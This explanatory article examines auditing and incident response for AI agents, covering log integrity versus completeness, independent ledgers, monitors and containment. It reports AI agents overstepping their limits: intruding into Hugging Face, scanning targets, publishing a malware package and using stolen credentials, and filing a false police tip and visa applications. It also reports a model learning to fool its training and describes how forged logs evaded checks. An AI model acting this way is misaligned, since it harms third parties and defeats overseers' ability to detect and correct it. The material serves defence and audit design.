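A hash chain with outside checkpoints shows whether anyone has changed the entries in a log, but it cannot reveal an event that no software recorded. Suppose the document agent emails the settlement memo to a journalist and the harness doesn't log it. The other entries still form an unbroken chain, their signatures are valid, and the auditor's checkpoints match.

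This log has integrity because its entries are unchanged, but it is incomplete because it omits a relevant event. Financial auditors also test for occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened. If the harness logs an email to counsel that it never sent, the entry fails that test even if nobody edits it afterwards. Signing and chaining the entries protects only their integrity.

### The gap in Microsoft Copilot's audit log

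When a user asks Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, to summarise a document, Copilot reads the file on the user's behalf, and Microsoft's audit log should show which file it read. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Zack Korman describes discovering on 4 July 2025 that the log omitted the file if the user asked Copilot not to link to it. He found the fault by accident while testing a product that relied on the log, so other users had probably triggered it without knowing.

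Accounts differ on how much was missing. Pistachio describes the log as empty and the access as leaving no trace. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports that the log contained an event for the conversation, but without the file's name. *AI assistant* (heise online, 2025) similarly describes an empty log entry. If the latter two accounts are right, an investigator could still have seen when an employee used Copilot, but a search for everyone who had read a particular file would have missed that employee. The ordinary file-access records would not have helped, because Microsoft deliberately logs these reads only as Copilot interactions.

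Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It rated the flaw "important" but did not plan to notify customers. Office 365 for IT Pros repeated the request after the fix and found the files listed. The fault may have existed for at least a year. Dark Reading's *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* reports that the security researcher Michael Bargury warned in August 2024 that attackers could use Copilot to take data out without producing logs. Korman later identified this as the same problem. Even if a customer had signed and chained every audit entry during that year, the log would still have been incomplete.

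### Three verdicts and five states of the evidence

An auditor with an incomplete log needs to know what it can still prove. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable if four things are settled before anyone reads the records:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed, who writes them, and whether the auditor can obtain them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

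The law firm's statement that "a person approves every external email" settles none of these. Zhao narrows the statement to the external emails with attachments that the agent sent in March. In Zhao's version, the firm claims that all of those emails complied with version 3 of policy P-7, which requires a person to approve a grant beforehand.

The verdict on this claim is "contradicted" if the records show that even one such email broke the policy. If the breach is a missing grant, the authorisation server's log must be complete for the relevant period, because otherwise the record of the grant may have been lost. The verdict is "supported" only if every such email complied and there is evidence that the records cover them all. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the record that would have settled the question.

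Zhao takes the claim through five states of the evidence, three of which involve emails already described.

| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, with an approval step and no limit on recipients | March claim undecidable |
| B | Three logs that agree on the email to counsel | This email complied |
| C | A delivery to a press address, a logged click, and no grant in the server's complete log | March claim contradicted |
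| D | An email with no recorded grant, from an hour for which the server's log is lost | This email undecidable |
| E | Three emails in the agent's log and four in the mail gateway's | Fourth email undecidable |

The auditor cannot decide State A because a configuration shows only what the agent could have done. In State B, the auditor can clear one email, but the March claim remains unsupported until they have matched every other delivery to a grant.

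In state E the agent's log passes every check on its signatures and hashes, but it has no entry for the fourth email. The email may have left by a route that the harness doesn't log, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's mail account. The authorisation server has no grant for the email, so if the agent sent it, the agent broke the policy. But the gateway recorded only the shared account, so the auditor cannot tell who sent it. A field in the gateway's log that identified the sending program would give the auditor this information.

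### Why an agent's own log cannot confirm good conduct

Zhao proves that the first three emails in state E could never have been enough to support the claim, however well the firm protected the log. The proof assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may leave actions out, but never records an action it did not take. It also assumes that independent writers, such as the mail gateway and the authorisation server, accurately record what passes through them, and that the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. Finally, it assumes that any approval the authorisation server records from Alvarez's account came from Alvarez.

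The argument then compares two possible histories of the same month.

1. In one history, the agent sends two emails, each with a valid grant, and logs both. The claim is true.
2. In the other, it also sends a third email without a grant and logs nothing about it. The claim is false.
3. The agent's log is identical in both histories. So are its signatures, its hash chain and any checkpoints, because they cover only the entries that the harness wrote.
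4. An auditor who reads only this log must reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the history with the third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the one without it.
5. A method that never gives a wrong verdict must therefore answer "undecidable".

The same argument applies to any log that the audited party writes alone, because one more violation could always have gone unrecorded. The argument fails at step 3 if there is a gateway log, because that log would include the third email. Approvals have the same problem. If only the agent's own interface records that Alvarez clicked a button, the record would be the same whether or not Alvarez clicked it.

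Proving a violation is much easier than proving compliance. A single email, checked against a complete grant log, can contradict a claim of compliance. Supporting the claim requires independent records that would have shown any violation, and even those may not be enough if the gateway can be bypassed.

The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is generous, since an attacker who controls the harness can write false log entries. Dropping the assumption would not help a company prove good conduct, but it would weaken some findings of misconduct. In state C, for example, the gateway shows that an email left from the shared account, but only the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent it. If that entry might be false, the auditor would need to know which program sent the email in state C too.

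### Sixteen frameworks and a false log that passed its checks

Zhao used made-up records and ran no agent, so the proof does not show how often logs are incomplete or whether a second record would help in practice. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Hearsay*. They first searched sixteen open-source agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. None kept one. Three kept an append-only log, but the program running the agent wrote it.

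An AI model read each framework's code and had to cite a file and line for every judgement. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that qualified. People did not check these judgements, but they checked the first model's judgements about other features of the frameworks. They agreed with it in 26 of 33 cases, just below the 80% minimum the researchers had set, so the researchers drew no conclusions about those features.

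Dai and colleagues then ran five of the harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5 and twice with DeepSeek V4 Pro, making 140 runs per model. Three of the harnesses also ran the tasks with GPT-5.5, which added 84 runs.

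To find out what a hash chain protects, researchers added one to the log of a harness called aider and altered aider to write false logs as it worked. In 14 runs, it left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a statement that the model had never made, saying that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because each hash covered exactly what aider had written.

The SWE-agent harness leaves some tool calls out of its records even when nobody tampers with them. It accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several together, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. It also fails to record some calls with arguments it doesn't accept. With GPT-5.5, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, affecting 19 of 28 runs. Most of these were rejected attempts, which can still be important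 evidence if the agent was trying to do something forbidden. Among 365 unaltered records, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent.

### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether readers could spot a false record. They made one change to each of 115 records by removing an entry, rewriting one or adding one for an event that never happened. They then showed altered and unaltered copies separately to three AI models and a panel of twenty people, with three people judging each copy.

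| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations partly because it wrongly flagged so many genuine records. The researchers had refined their editing program until Sonnet, shown both copies side by side, could no longer reliably pick the altered one, so cruder tampering would probably be easier to notice. The human participants were volunteers who knew the researchers, not professional auditors, and might have done better with training.

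Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. It flagged all 14 records with the invented test result, but when asked only to describe what had happened, it repeated that result as the agent's own report every time. An investigator who asks a model to summarise a log may therefore get a summary that repeats the false entry.

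The models were much better at diagnosing software faults from the records, naming the right one in 74–91% of runs. But they overestimated how much independent evidence they had. Sonnet classified 87% of the passages it quoted as resting on more than the agent's own words, compared with 69% under fixed rules. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. A correct and well-argued answer from one of these models is therefore not evidence that the record is complete.

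### An outside ledger

Dai and colleagues next gave the auditor a second account to compare with the harness's log. A separate program kept a ledger of every message between the harness and the model, every process that started on the machine, and every file that changed. Software then checked the log against the ledger for omissions, which appeared only in the ledger, and for inventions or rewrites, which appeared only in the log.

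The comparison needs rules for dividing each harness's record into entries, and exemptions for legitimate differences, such as an output that the harness shortened before sending it to the model. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers finalised all the rules and exemptions before the first run. The software read one record at a time, as an auditor would.

| Records | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
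|---|---|---|
| Aider runs that logged falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| DeepSeek runs | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses, added later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The GPT-5.5 results are the strongest evidence. The software raised only one false alarm on the DeepSeek runs, but that result depends on exemptions the researchers added after reading some of those records. With only the exemptions named beforehand, it would have flagged 37 of the 115. The same rules that raised no false alarms in the GPT-5.5 tests flagged all 84 of those records when the researchers compared each with the ledger from a different task, so the rules were not too lax to catch anything. The software also correctly reported 15 unaltered SWE-agent records as incomplete, because they were missing tool calls.

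An AI model that knew the rules then tried to add false entries undetected. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the software checked only whether the ledger contained that sentence. The researchers changed one line so that a single ledger entry could no longer validate repeated messages, and all 50 attempts in a second round failed. The stricter version wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness, cline.

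A harness can also give the model false information. In 14 further runs, the researchers made a harness change failing test results to passing ones before either the model or the log received them. The false results therefore also appeared in the ledger's record of model traffic, which would not have revealed the change on its own. But the ledger also contained each test's exit code, a number that the operating system reports when a program ends. The exit codes revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, with no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

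### Limits and failed predictions

The ledger has gaps. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so a harness can alter it without creating a mismatch in the model traffic. In the main GPT-5.5 test, one of the two missed alterations changed a final result from "failed" to "passed". The comparison also ignores prompts that the harness writes. One team operated every system, and all the tasks were programming jobs of at most seven minutes, so performance on a week-long business process is unknown.

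Dai and colleagues registered 59 predictions for their later experiments, and 45 held as written. Several of the failed predictions concerned the ledger. They expected to catch at least 85% of invented entries in cline but caught 8 of 10, and they expected to catch at least 90% of rewrites in opencode, another harness, but caught 5 of 7. Their registered program also found only 3 of 8 omissions in opencode because it could not read the exported database properly. It found all 8 after they decoded the export. The 52 of 56 in the table includes that correction, and without it the figure would be 47.

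They had also predicted that storage would grow by no more than a tenth over the harness's own records, but it grew by more. The ledger's essential contents took up 1.08 times the space of the records it checked, but the version they ran used 2.78 times as much because it saved a new copy whenever a harness rewrote its file. The proxy added only about a millisecond to a model call.

### Building a second writer for the document agent

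A second writer is a party, outside the agent and its harness, that keeps a separate record of the agent's actions. The ledger in *Hearsay* is one example, but it would show the law firm only that the model had issued a request to send an email, not whether the email was delivered. To confirm delivery, the firm needs a record made where the action takes effect. The firm could set one up as follows.

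1. The firm lists the actions that could do serious harm, such as external emails, payments and deletions, and makes each kind pass through a gateway outside the agent. It closes every other route.
2. The gateway writes its own entry for each email, with the sending program, the recipient, the time, the correlation identifier and a hash that it calculates from the attachment.
3. The entries go to storage that neither the agent nor the harness can write to.
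4. Every few minutes, software matches the gateway's entries with the agent's in both directions, and checks each delivery against a grant.

The third step is easy to get wrong. In their early runs, Dai and colleagues used the same database account for the harness's records and the outside ledger, so the harness could have added entries to the ledger. They later created separate accounts, each able to add only its own kind of entry. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give a hypothetical example of an update agent with permission to write anywhere on a company's devices. An insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

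The software in step 4 has to match individual emails, because totals can agree, by chance or by design, even when the entries differ. Suppose the agent's log and the gateway's log both list 60 emails for one day. Matching them by identifier, recipient and attachment gives 59 pairs and leaves two emails unmatched, one to a journalist that appears only in the gateway's log and one to counsel that appears only in the agent's. A compromised harness could have produced this mismatch by sending the memo to the journalist and inventing the harmless email to counsel to keep the totals equal.

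| Where the entry appears | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Only in the gateway's log | The harness omitted it, or somebody else used the account |
| Only in the agent's log | The harness invented it, or the email failed before reaching the gateway |
| In both, with different details | One log has the wrong recipient or attachment |

An unmatched entry is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove an attack. The firm will also need exemptions for harmless mismatches, such as an email still waiting in a queue. It should define these exemptions by an entry's type or position rather than its wording. Dai and colleagues dropped a draft exemption for entries containing certain error messages, because an attacker could include those messages in a false entry.

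A second record also creates obligations. Office 365 for IT Pros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that the other side in a lawsuit could demand a file as possibly relevant if records show Copilot opened it while searching for an answer. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields needed to reach a verdict, with limits on access and retention.

### Actions that bypass the gateway

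If the agent uploads the memo to a website instead of emailing it, the mail gateway does not record the upload. If the harness omits it too, the two email logs still match. The records are then the same whether or not the upload happened, so Zhao's proof still applies despite the added email gateway.

An agent can bypass the gateway even when no attacker is involved. In Kodathala's tests, models used built-in tools instead of the gateway whenever those tools were available. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools may operate outside what a company monitors. The company therefore has to block other routes at the network level and test the block. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

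Reconciliation only compares actions that at least one log recorded, so it cannot replace such a block. Zhao notes that an auditor cannot establish from these records that no bypass exists. Evidence of that has to come from the network's configuration and from attempts to break out.

### Shared accounts

In state E, the second writer recorded the fourth email, but the entry was inconclusive because the account was shared. A person using the agent's account can make the agent appear at fault, and a compromised agent's emails can be mistaken for ones that people sent. If staff send 20 emails a day from the agent's account, the software will report 20 mismatches a day, and reviewers will soon learn to ignore them.

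Most of this ambiguity would disappear if the document agent had its own account and the gateway recorded which program connected. These changes would not help if an attacker copied the agent's credential and used it elsewhere. The gateway would then attribute the email to the agent, while the harness would correctly have no entry for it. The mismatch would still be a useful warning that somebody is using the agent's identity outside the harness.

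### A second writer with the same administrator

If one administrator manages both the harness's log and the gateway's, that person or an attacker with their password can delete the record of an email from both, and the remaining entries will still match. Although the logs are separate files, their writers are not independent in Zhao's sense.

The same problem can arise without dishonesty. Suppose the agent sends 10,000 emails a year, the harness fails to log 2% of them and the gateway fails to log 1%. If the failures are independent, both logs will miss about 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2 emails. If both logs depend on the same storage system, and every gateway failure happens during an outage that also stops the harness from logging, both will miss the same 100 emails.

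The firm can assign the two logs to different teams with separate passwords and storage. In Zhao's example, the IT department supplies the gateway's log and an identity team supplies the server's. This separation is enough if the firm only wants to check whether the team running the agent followed the rules. A client suing it might reasonably object that both teams work for the firm. Sending checkpoints of the gateway's log to an outsider would expose later deletions, but the firm could still have configured the gateway not to log certain emails.

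The best answer to that objection is a record held by another organisation. Whoever ran Dai and colleagues' system could also have rewritten its ledger, so they retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from the main GPT-5.5 test. Every copy matched the ledger exactly. When they later tested cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls, so a company relying on such records should check beforehand that the provider keeps them all. For an email, the recipient's mail provider could hold the independent record, though the firm may need the recipient's cooperation or a court order to see it.

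## Detecting a compromised agent, stopping it and recovering

Logs limit harm only if a person or a program acts on them while there is still damage to prevent. Because the gateway keeps its own log, the law firm can find out that its agent emailed the settlement memo to a journalist. But if an auditor first reads that log at the end of the quarter, it will be too late to protect the client.

### How much an agent can do before someone stops it

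Time to detect is the period from the agent's first harmful action until someone recognises the problem. Time to contain is the period from then until the agent can do no further harm. Time to recover is the period from containment until the firm has restored its data and can trust the system again. Published averages are hard to compare because some reports measure containment from the start of the incident or include part of the recovery.

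Damage builds up during detection and containment, until the attacker runs out of things to reach:

documents exposed = the smaller of (rate × time before revocation) and (documents within reach)

Suppose an attacker controls the document agent and copies 10 documents a minute. The table compares a credential for all 40 matter folders with a credential for one folder.

| Time before revocation | All folders (20,000 documents) | One folder (500 documents) |
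|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50 | 50 |
| 1 hour | 600 | 500 |
| 12 hours | 7,200 | 500 |
| 2 days | 20,000 | 500 |

With the narrow credential, the attacker has the whole folder after 50 minutes, so a response that takes an hour protects none of it. A grant that expires after 30 minutes would limit the loss to 300 documents even if nobody noticed the compromise, at least until the agent received a new grant for its next task.

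The firm can use the same formula to decide what to improve. If detection takes an hour and revocation takes a minute, halving the revocation time saves 5 documents and halving the detection time saves 300.

Ten actions a minute is a plausible rate. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives a daily peak of 7,677 actions, on Saturday 11 July, which averages 5.3 a minute over 24 hours.

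### From the alert to the suspension

At 02:00 on a Saturday, the document agent tries to email the settlement memo to a journalist. The gateway blocks the email, and the agent tries other addresses. After five blocked emails in ten minutes, one of the firm's rules triggers an alert. The firm also has a baseline, a statistical picture of the agent's normal behaviour, in which a task involves 20 to 60 documents. The agent has opened 400 since midnight, which triggers a second alert.

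Rules are easy to explain and rarely raise false alarms, but they catch only what somebody thought of. A baseline can catch a new kind of attack, but it also flags legitimate tasks of unusual size, such as preparing for a long trial. The firm needs to check the baseline whenever it changes the model, as the case of Anthropic's outage agent showed.

The firm can't count on outsiders to raise the alarm. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the organisations affected by the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July had noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them. In one of those incidents, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets before it got into a company's application. A simple limit on outgoing connections would probably have flagged the scanning at the source. The model stopped on its own after concluding that the system was not part of the exercise, but a company can't rely on an agent to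 do that.

Once the alert comes in, the gateway should refuse all requests from the agent. Sending a stop order to the harness is not enough, because an attacker who controls the harness can ignore it. The firm should also disconnect the agent's container from the network and freeze the container instead of deleting it, since its memory may hold the injected prompt and traces of what the attacker ran. On a platform like Agyn, which stops idle pods after five minutes, the firm has to switch off the automatic clean-up first.

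### Revoking grants and stopping child agents

The authorisation server now revokes the agent's grants, including any refresh tokens. The revocation takes full effect only when the slowest gateway applies it. If one gateway fetches the list of revoked grants only every five minutes, the attacker may copy another 50 documents from the store behind it after the firm believes it has stopped the agent.

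The document agent may also have started child agents, for example to translate a letter or check citations, and these can keep running after it stops. If five child agents each start five more, the parent has 30 descendants. The server can revoke all their grants with one order if it stored the parent's identifier with every grant it issued to a child. That order would not affect a child that runs on its own standing key.

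Any password or token that the agent could read also needs replacing, even if no log shows that the agent used it. Hugging Face revoked the credentials it knew the intruder had touched, began replacing others as a precaution, and advised its users to replace their access tokens, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

A company cannot revoke access at another organisation, so it has to ask. When Hugging Face published its disclosure of an attack on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible. The models were OpenAI's, running in a test. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI finished its own investigation and asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved. OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the attack when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Until then, each company had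 investigated its own side of the incident without knowing that the other was doing the same. They might have made the connection sooner if the agent had had an identity that other organisations could recognise and a contact address for reporting its misbehaviour.

### Preserving evidence and finding other affected agents

The firm contains the compromised agent first, because an attacker who is still connected can keep deleting files. Before anyone repairs the server, the firm then copies the frozen container, the agent's stored notes and configuration, and the logs from the harness, the gateway and the authorisation server. It also gives hashes of these copies to someone outside the firm, as it does with log checkpoints.

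Investigators then look for other compromised agents. They search the document store for the hash of the opposing party's PDF to find every agent that read it. They also check agents that use the same tools or shared memory, and agents that received messages from the compromised one. A search covers only the records that somebody thought to include, which is why Anthropic's first scan missed the January incident.

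Hugging Face investigated an intrusion by an AI agent. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's explanation that it had to connect thousands of weak signals from several systems, and that the successful path was "hidden inside the noise" of thousands of failed attempts. The company used agents built on language models to analyse the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours rather than the usual days. Its technical report of 27 July grouped about 17,600 actions into 6,280 clusters.

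Hugging Face first tried models from commercial providers, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in it inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and vet such a model before they need one. This seems sound, since there is little time to test a replacement during an incident.

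AI had also raised the alarm: a language model sorted the security telemetry, and several signals together exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face gives no false-alarm rate for the detector, so the case shows only that such a detector can work. The reconstruction covers about four and a half days, and the agent spent part of that time in other parties' systems before it reached Hugging Face. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change may matter more than a better detector, because the intruder had moved through the company's internal systems over a weekend.

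### Returning to a known good state

A firm can't know which backup of an agent's memory to restore until it has rebuilt the timeline and found when the compromise began. Suppose a document agent read a malicious PDF on Thursday and saved a note that any summary should also go to the attacker's address, and the alert came on Saturday. Restoring Friday's backup would bring back the planted note. The firm needs Wednesday's backup, but it then loses two days of legitimate notes unless someone checks them and puts them back.

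Recovery must also remove the cause, or the restored agent will read the same PDF and save the same note. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar repair to a model in training. In February, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to fool its training process. Anthropic went back to a version from before the behaviour appeared, losing three days of training, and changed the training tasks so that the model would not learn the behaviour again.

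Servers need the same caution. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines, closed the route the intruder had used to get in, and checked that its published software packages were clean. Rebuilding a server from an approved copy is safer than cleaning it, because investigators can remove only the changes they find. The law firm could then return the agent to work with narrower permissions for a week and have a lawyer approve every email.

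### Actions that need approval beforehand

Restoration works only for things the firm controls.

| Action | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|
| Editing a document | Yes, from a backup that the agent cannot delete |
| Paying a supplier | Perhaps, if the bank or the supplier cooperates |
| Submitting an official form | Perhaps, if the office has not yet acted on it |
| Publishing a software package | Only in part, because installed copies remain |
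| Emailing a confidential memo | No, once somebody has read it |

During testing, Claude published a malware package on PyPI, and one of the systems that installed it belonged to a security company. Claude then obtained and used that company's credentials, and removing the package from PyPI could not undo that.

The firm must check actions in the lower rows before the gateway lets them through. The list of such actions should be short, so that people keep reading the requests. For less serious actions, the firm can use a delay instead. If the gateway holds each external email for ten minutes, the firm can still stop it if an alert comes in that time, though lawyers who need to reply quickly will dislike the wait.

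### A false police tip and twenty visa applications

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including running commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms and accessing restricted data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the intrusions it had disclosed earlier.

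In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information on unsolved murders. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The tip had gone to spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to an October 2026 Fortune article. The two months cover both detection and reporting, so Anthropic may have found the tip some time before it told the police. This makes little difference to the police, because a detective could have acted on the tip at any time until Anthropic reported it.

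Tests of Claude also led to 20 applications for US visas, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Officials had not processed any of the applications when they came to light. The harm stayed small in both cases partly because one receiving office had a spam filter and the other had a queue. The three-month gap suggests that nobody noticed the first application in time to prevent the rest.

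In August, Anthropic was also introducing a classifier that monitors evaluations in real time. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This cuts the time to contain to practically zero for any action the classifier recognises. It did not prevent the visa applications, either because it did not yet cover those tests or because filling in a form on a public website did not count as an escape. A company that installs such a monitor should ask which harmful actions the monitor would classify as normal.

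Anthropic notified every agency involved, briefed the White House, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension prevents a repeat in those tests without relying on faster detection, but a company whose agent needs the web cannot do the same. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that the White House now requires disclosure.

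### Log volume and false alarms

The law firm's fifty agents together produce 5 log entries a second, or 432,000 a day. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless entry in a thousand, it raises 432 false alarms a day, which would take 36 hours to check at five minutes each. Suppose the firm raises an alert only if a second, independent signal agrees, and that this signal wrongly agrees 1% of the time. False alarms then fall to about four a day, but the firm misses any attack that triggers only one of the signals. There could also be more false alarms than this, because the signals may not be independent. A large and unusual task, for example, can set off both.

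Anthropic handled a much larger volume in two stages. When it widened its search for unauthorised access, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan flagged, and found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. At one transcript a minute, a person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to review the flagged transcripts. Review at this scale is impractical without software, but the result then depends on what the reviewing model can identify as an incident.

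People can also mishandle correct alerts. When Anthropic's monitors flagged faulty training tasks, reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Under new procedures OpenAI announced in August 2026, monitoring tools should alert its teams within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation, according to Fortune (2026). An unresolved alert therefore stops the work, whereas in many companies it would wait in a queue. The rule doesn't protect against a reviewer who confidently dismisses a real problem.

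Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes the monitoring behind these alerts. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the tool actions and the order of events. Only likely violations of critical boundaries go to people. OpenAI put the compute cost of the new monitoring at 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Close monitoring can therefore be a large expense, though a law firm can't estimate its own costs from this figure because its agents need less scrutiny than a frontier model in training.

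### When the shutdown causes the outage

An automatic shutdown can do more harm than the event that triggered it. An agent that stops halfway through a task may have paid an invoice without recording the payment, so its replacement pays it again. If fifty agents share one identity, suspending that identity stops all of them. An attacker who learns what triggers a shutdown can also cause one, perhaps by sending a law firm a PDF full of suspicious phrases on the morning of a court deadline.

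Whether to stop an agent on an uncertain alert depends on how much stopping a real attack would save and how much a needless stop would cost. Suppose one alert in twenty is real, and stopping a real attack early saves £40,000. Stopping the agent on every alert then saves an average of 0.05 × £40,000 = £2,000 per alert. If a needless stop costs £500, the average cost is 0.95 × £500 = £475 per alert, so the firm should stop the agent automatically. For an agent that files court papers, a needless stop might cost £10,000, and the average cost of £9,500 would exceed the £2,000 saving.

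Even with that second result, the firm should respond to the alert. It can stop the agent from emailing strangers, let it continue filing papers with the court, and call a person to decide the rest. It should also write the agent's tasks so that a replacement can tell which steps are complete, and keep a manual procedure for urgent work.

OpenAI's pauses are the best-documented examples of the disruption caused by stopping AI systems. In limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era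 of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that its largest planned training run remained on hold. Many other workloads also stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments.

Days earlier, Anthropic had argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models while its safeguards held, The Next Web reports. Yet it had stopped higher-risk training environments for several weeks and some evaluations for a shorter time. The two companies differed mainly over how much to stop at once.

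After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, this time pausing both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Its November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

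At the law firm's rate of 10 documents a minute, an agent could copy 300 documents during a 30-minute wait for an alert, and about six more in the 35 seconds after somebody gives the order to stop it. Stopping the model's output may not stop a script that the agent has already started, and a stolen token still works from another computer, so the firm would also need to stop processes and revoke credentials. It can measure how long all of this takes by running a drill on a harmless agent, preferably at a weekend.

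## Whether zero trust is enough for AI agents

The law firm's drill would test two ordinary zero-trust measures, revoking grants and refusing requests at a gateway, on a new kind of user. Security specialists disagree about how much such measures can protect a company from its own agents. Some want companies to manage agents within their existing frameworks, while others want to keep zero trust but rebuild its controls. A few argue that access checks are not enough, because an attacker can hijack an agent that has passed every check.

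### Agents as ordinary IT systems

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote its May 2026 guidance on securing AI agents with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" because they run on software and hardware, use networks and face many of the usual threats. They advise companies to secure agents with established practices such as least privilege, layered defences and incident response, and they list zero trust among the frameworks to use before deploying an agent.

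They divide the risks into five categories.

| Category | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity. | A calendar bot can read every employee's meetings. |
| Design and configuration | A poor set-up creates a weakness before the agent starts work. | The system checks a permission at start-up and never again. |
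| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker manipulates it. | An agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. |
| Structural | Connected agents and tools pass their failures on. | Agents hand an unclear task back and forth until the system runs short of resources. |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which component caused a result. | Several agents help approve a payment, and each keeps only part of the record. |

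Privilege and configuration problems occur with any software account. Behaviour problems are less familiar, since a conventional patching program does not switch off updates to meet a target. The agencies acknowledge that rules designed for people do not always work for agents, and that standards for agents are immature. They therefore favour managing agents within existing frameworks, with some controls added.

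### Zero trust with rebuilt controls

Anthropic wants zero trust to take a "new shape", with identities based on cryptographic keys, permissions limited to one task, memory protected against planted instructions, and defences as fast as automated attackers. Its guide also adopts "least agency", a term from the security organisation OWASP for limits on what an agent may do with each tool and how often. For example, the document agent might have access to the mail system, but only to save drafts.

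*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a critique of Anthropic's guide, concludes that zero trust "didn't need a rewrite" and that least agency is just least privilege extended to software that can act on its own. It reports that Sean Connelly, who co-wrote the NIST publication, also thinks the basic practices still apply, though he recommended the guide for supporting least agency.

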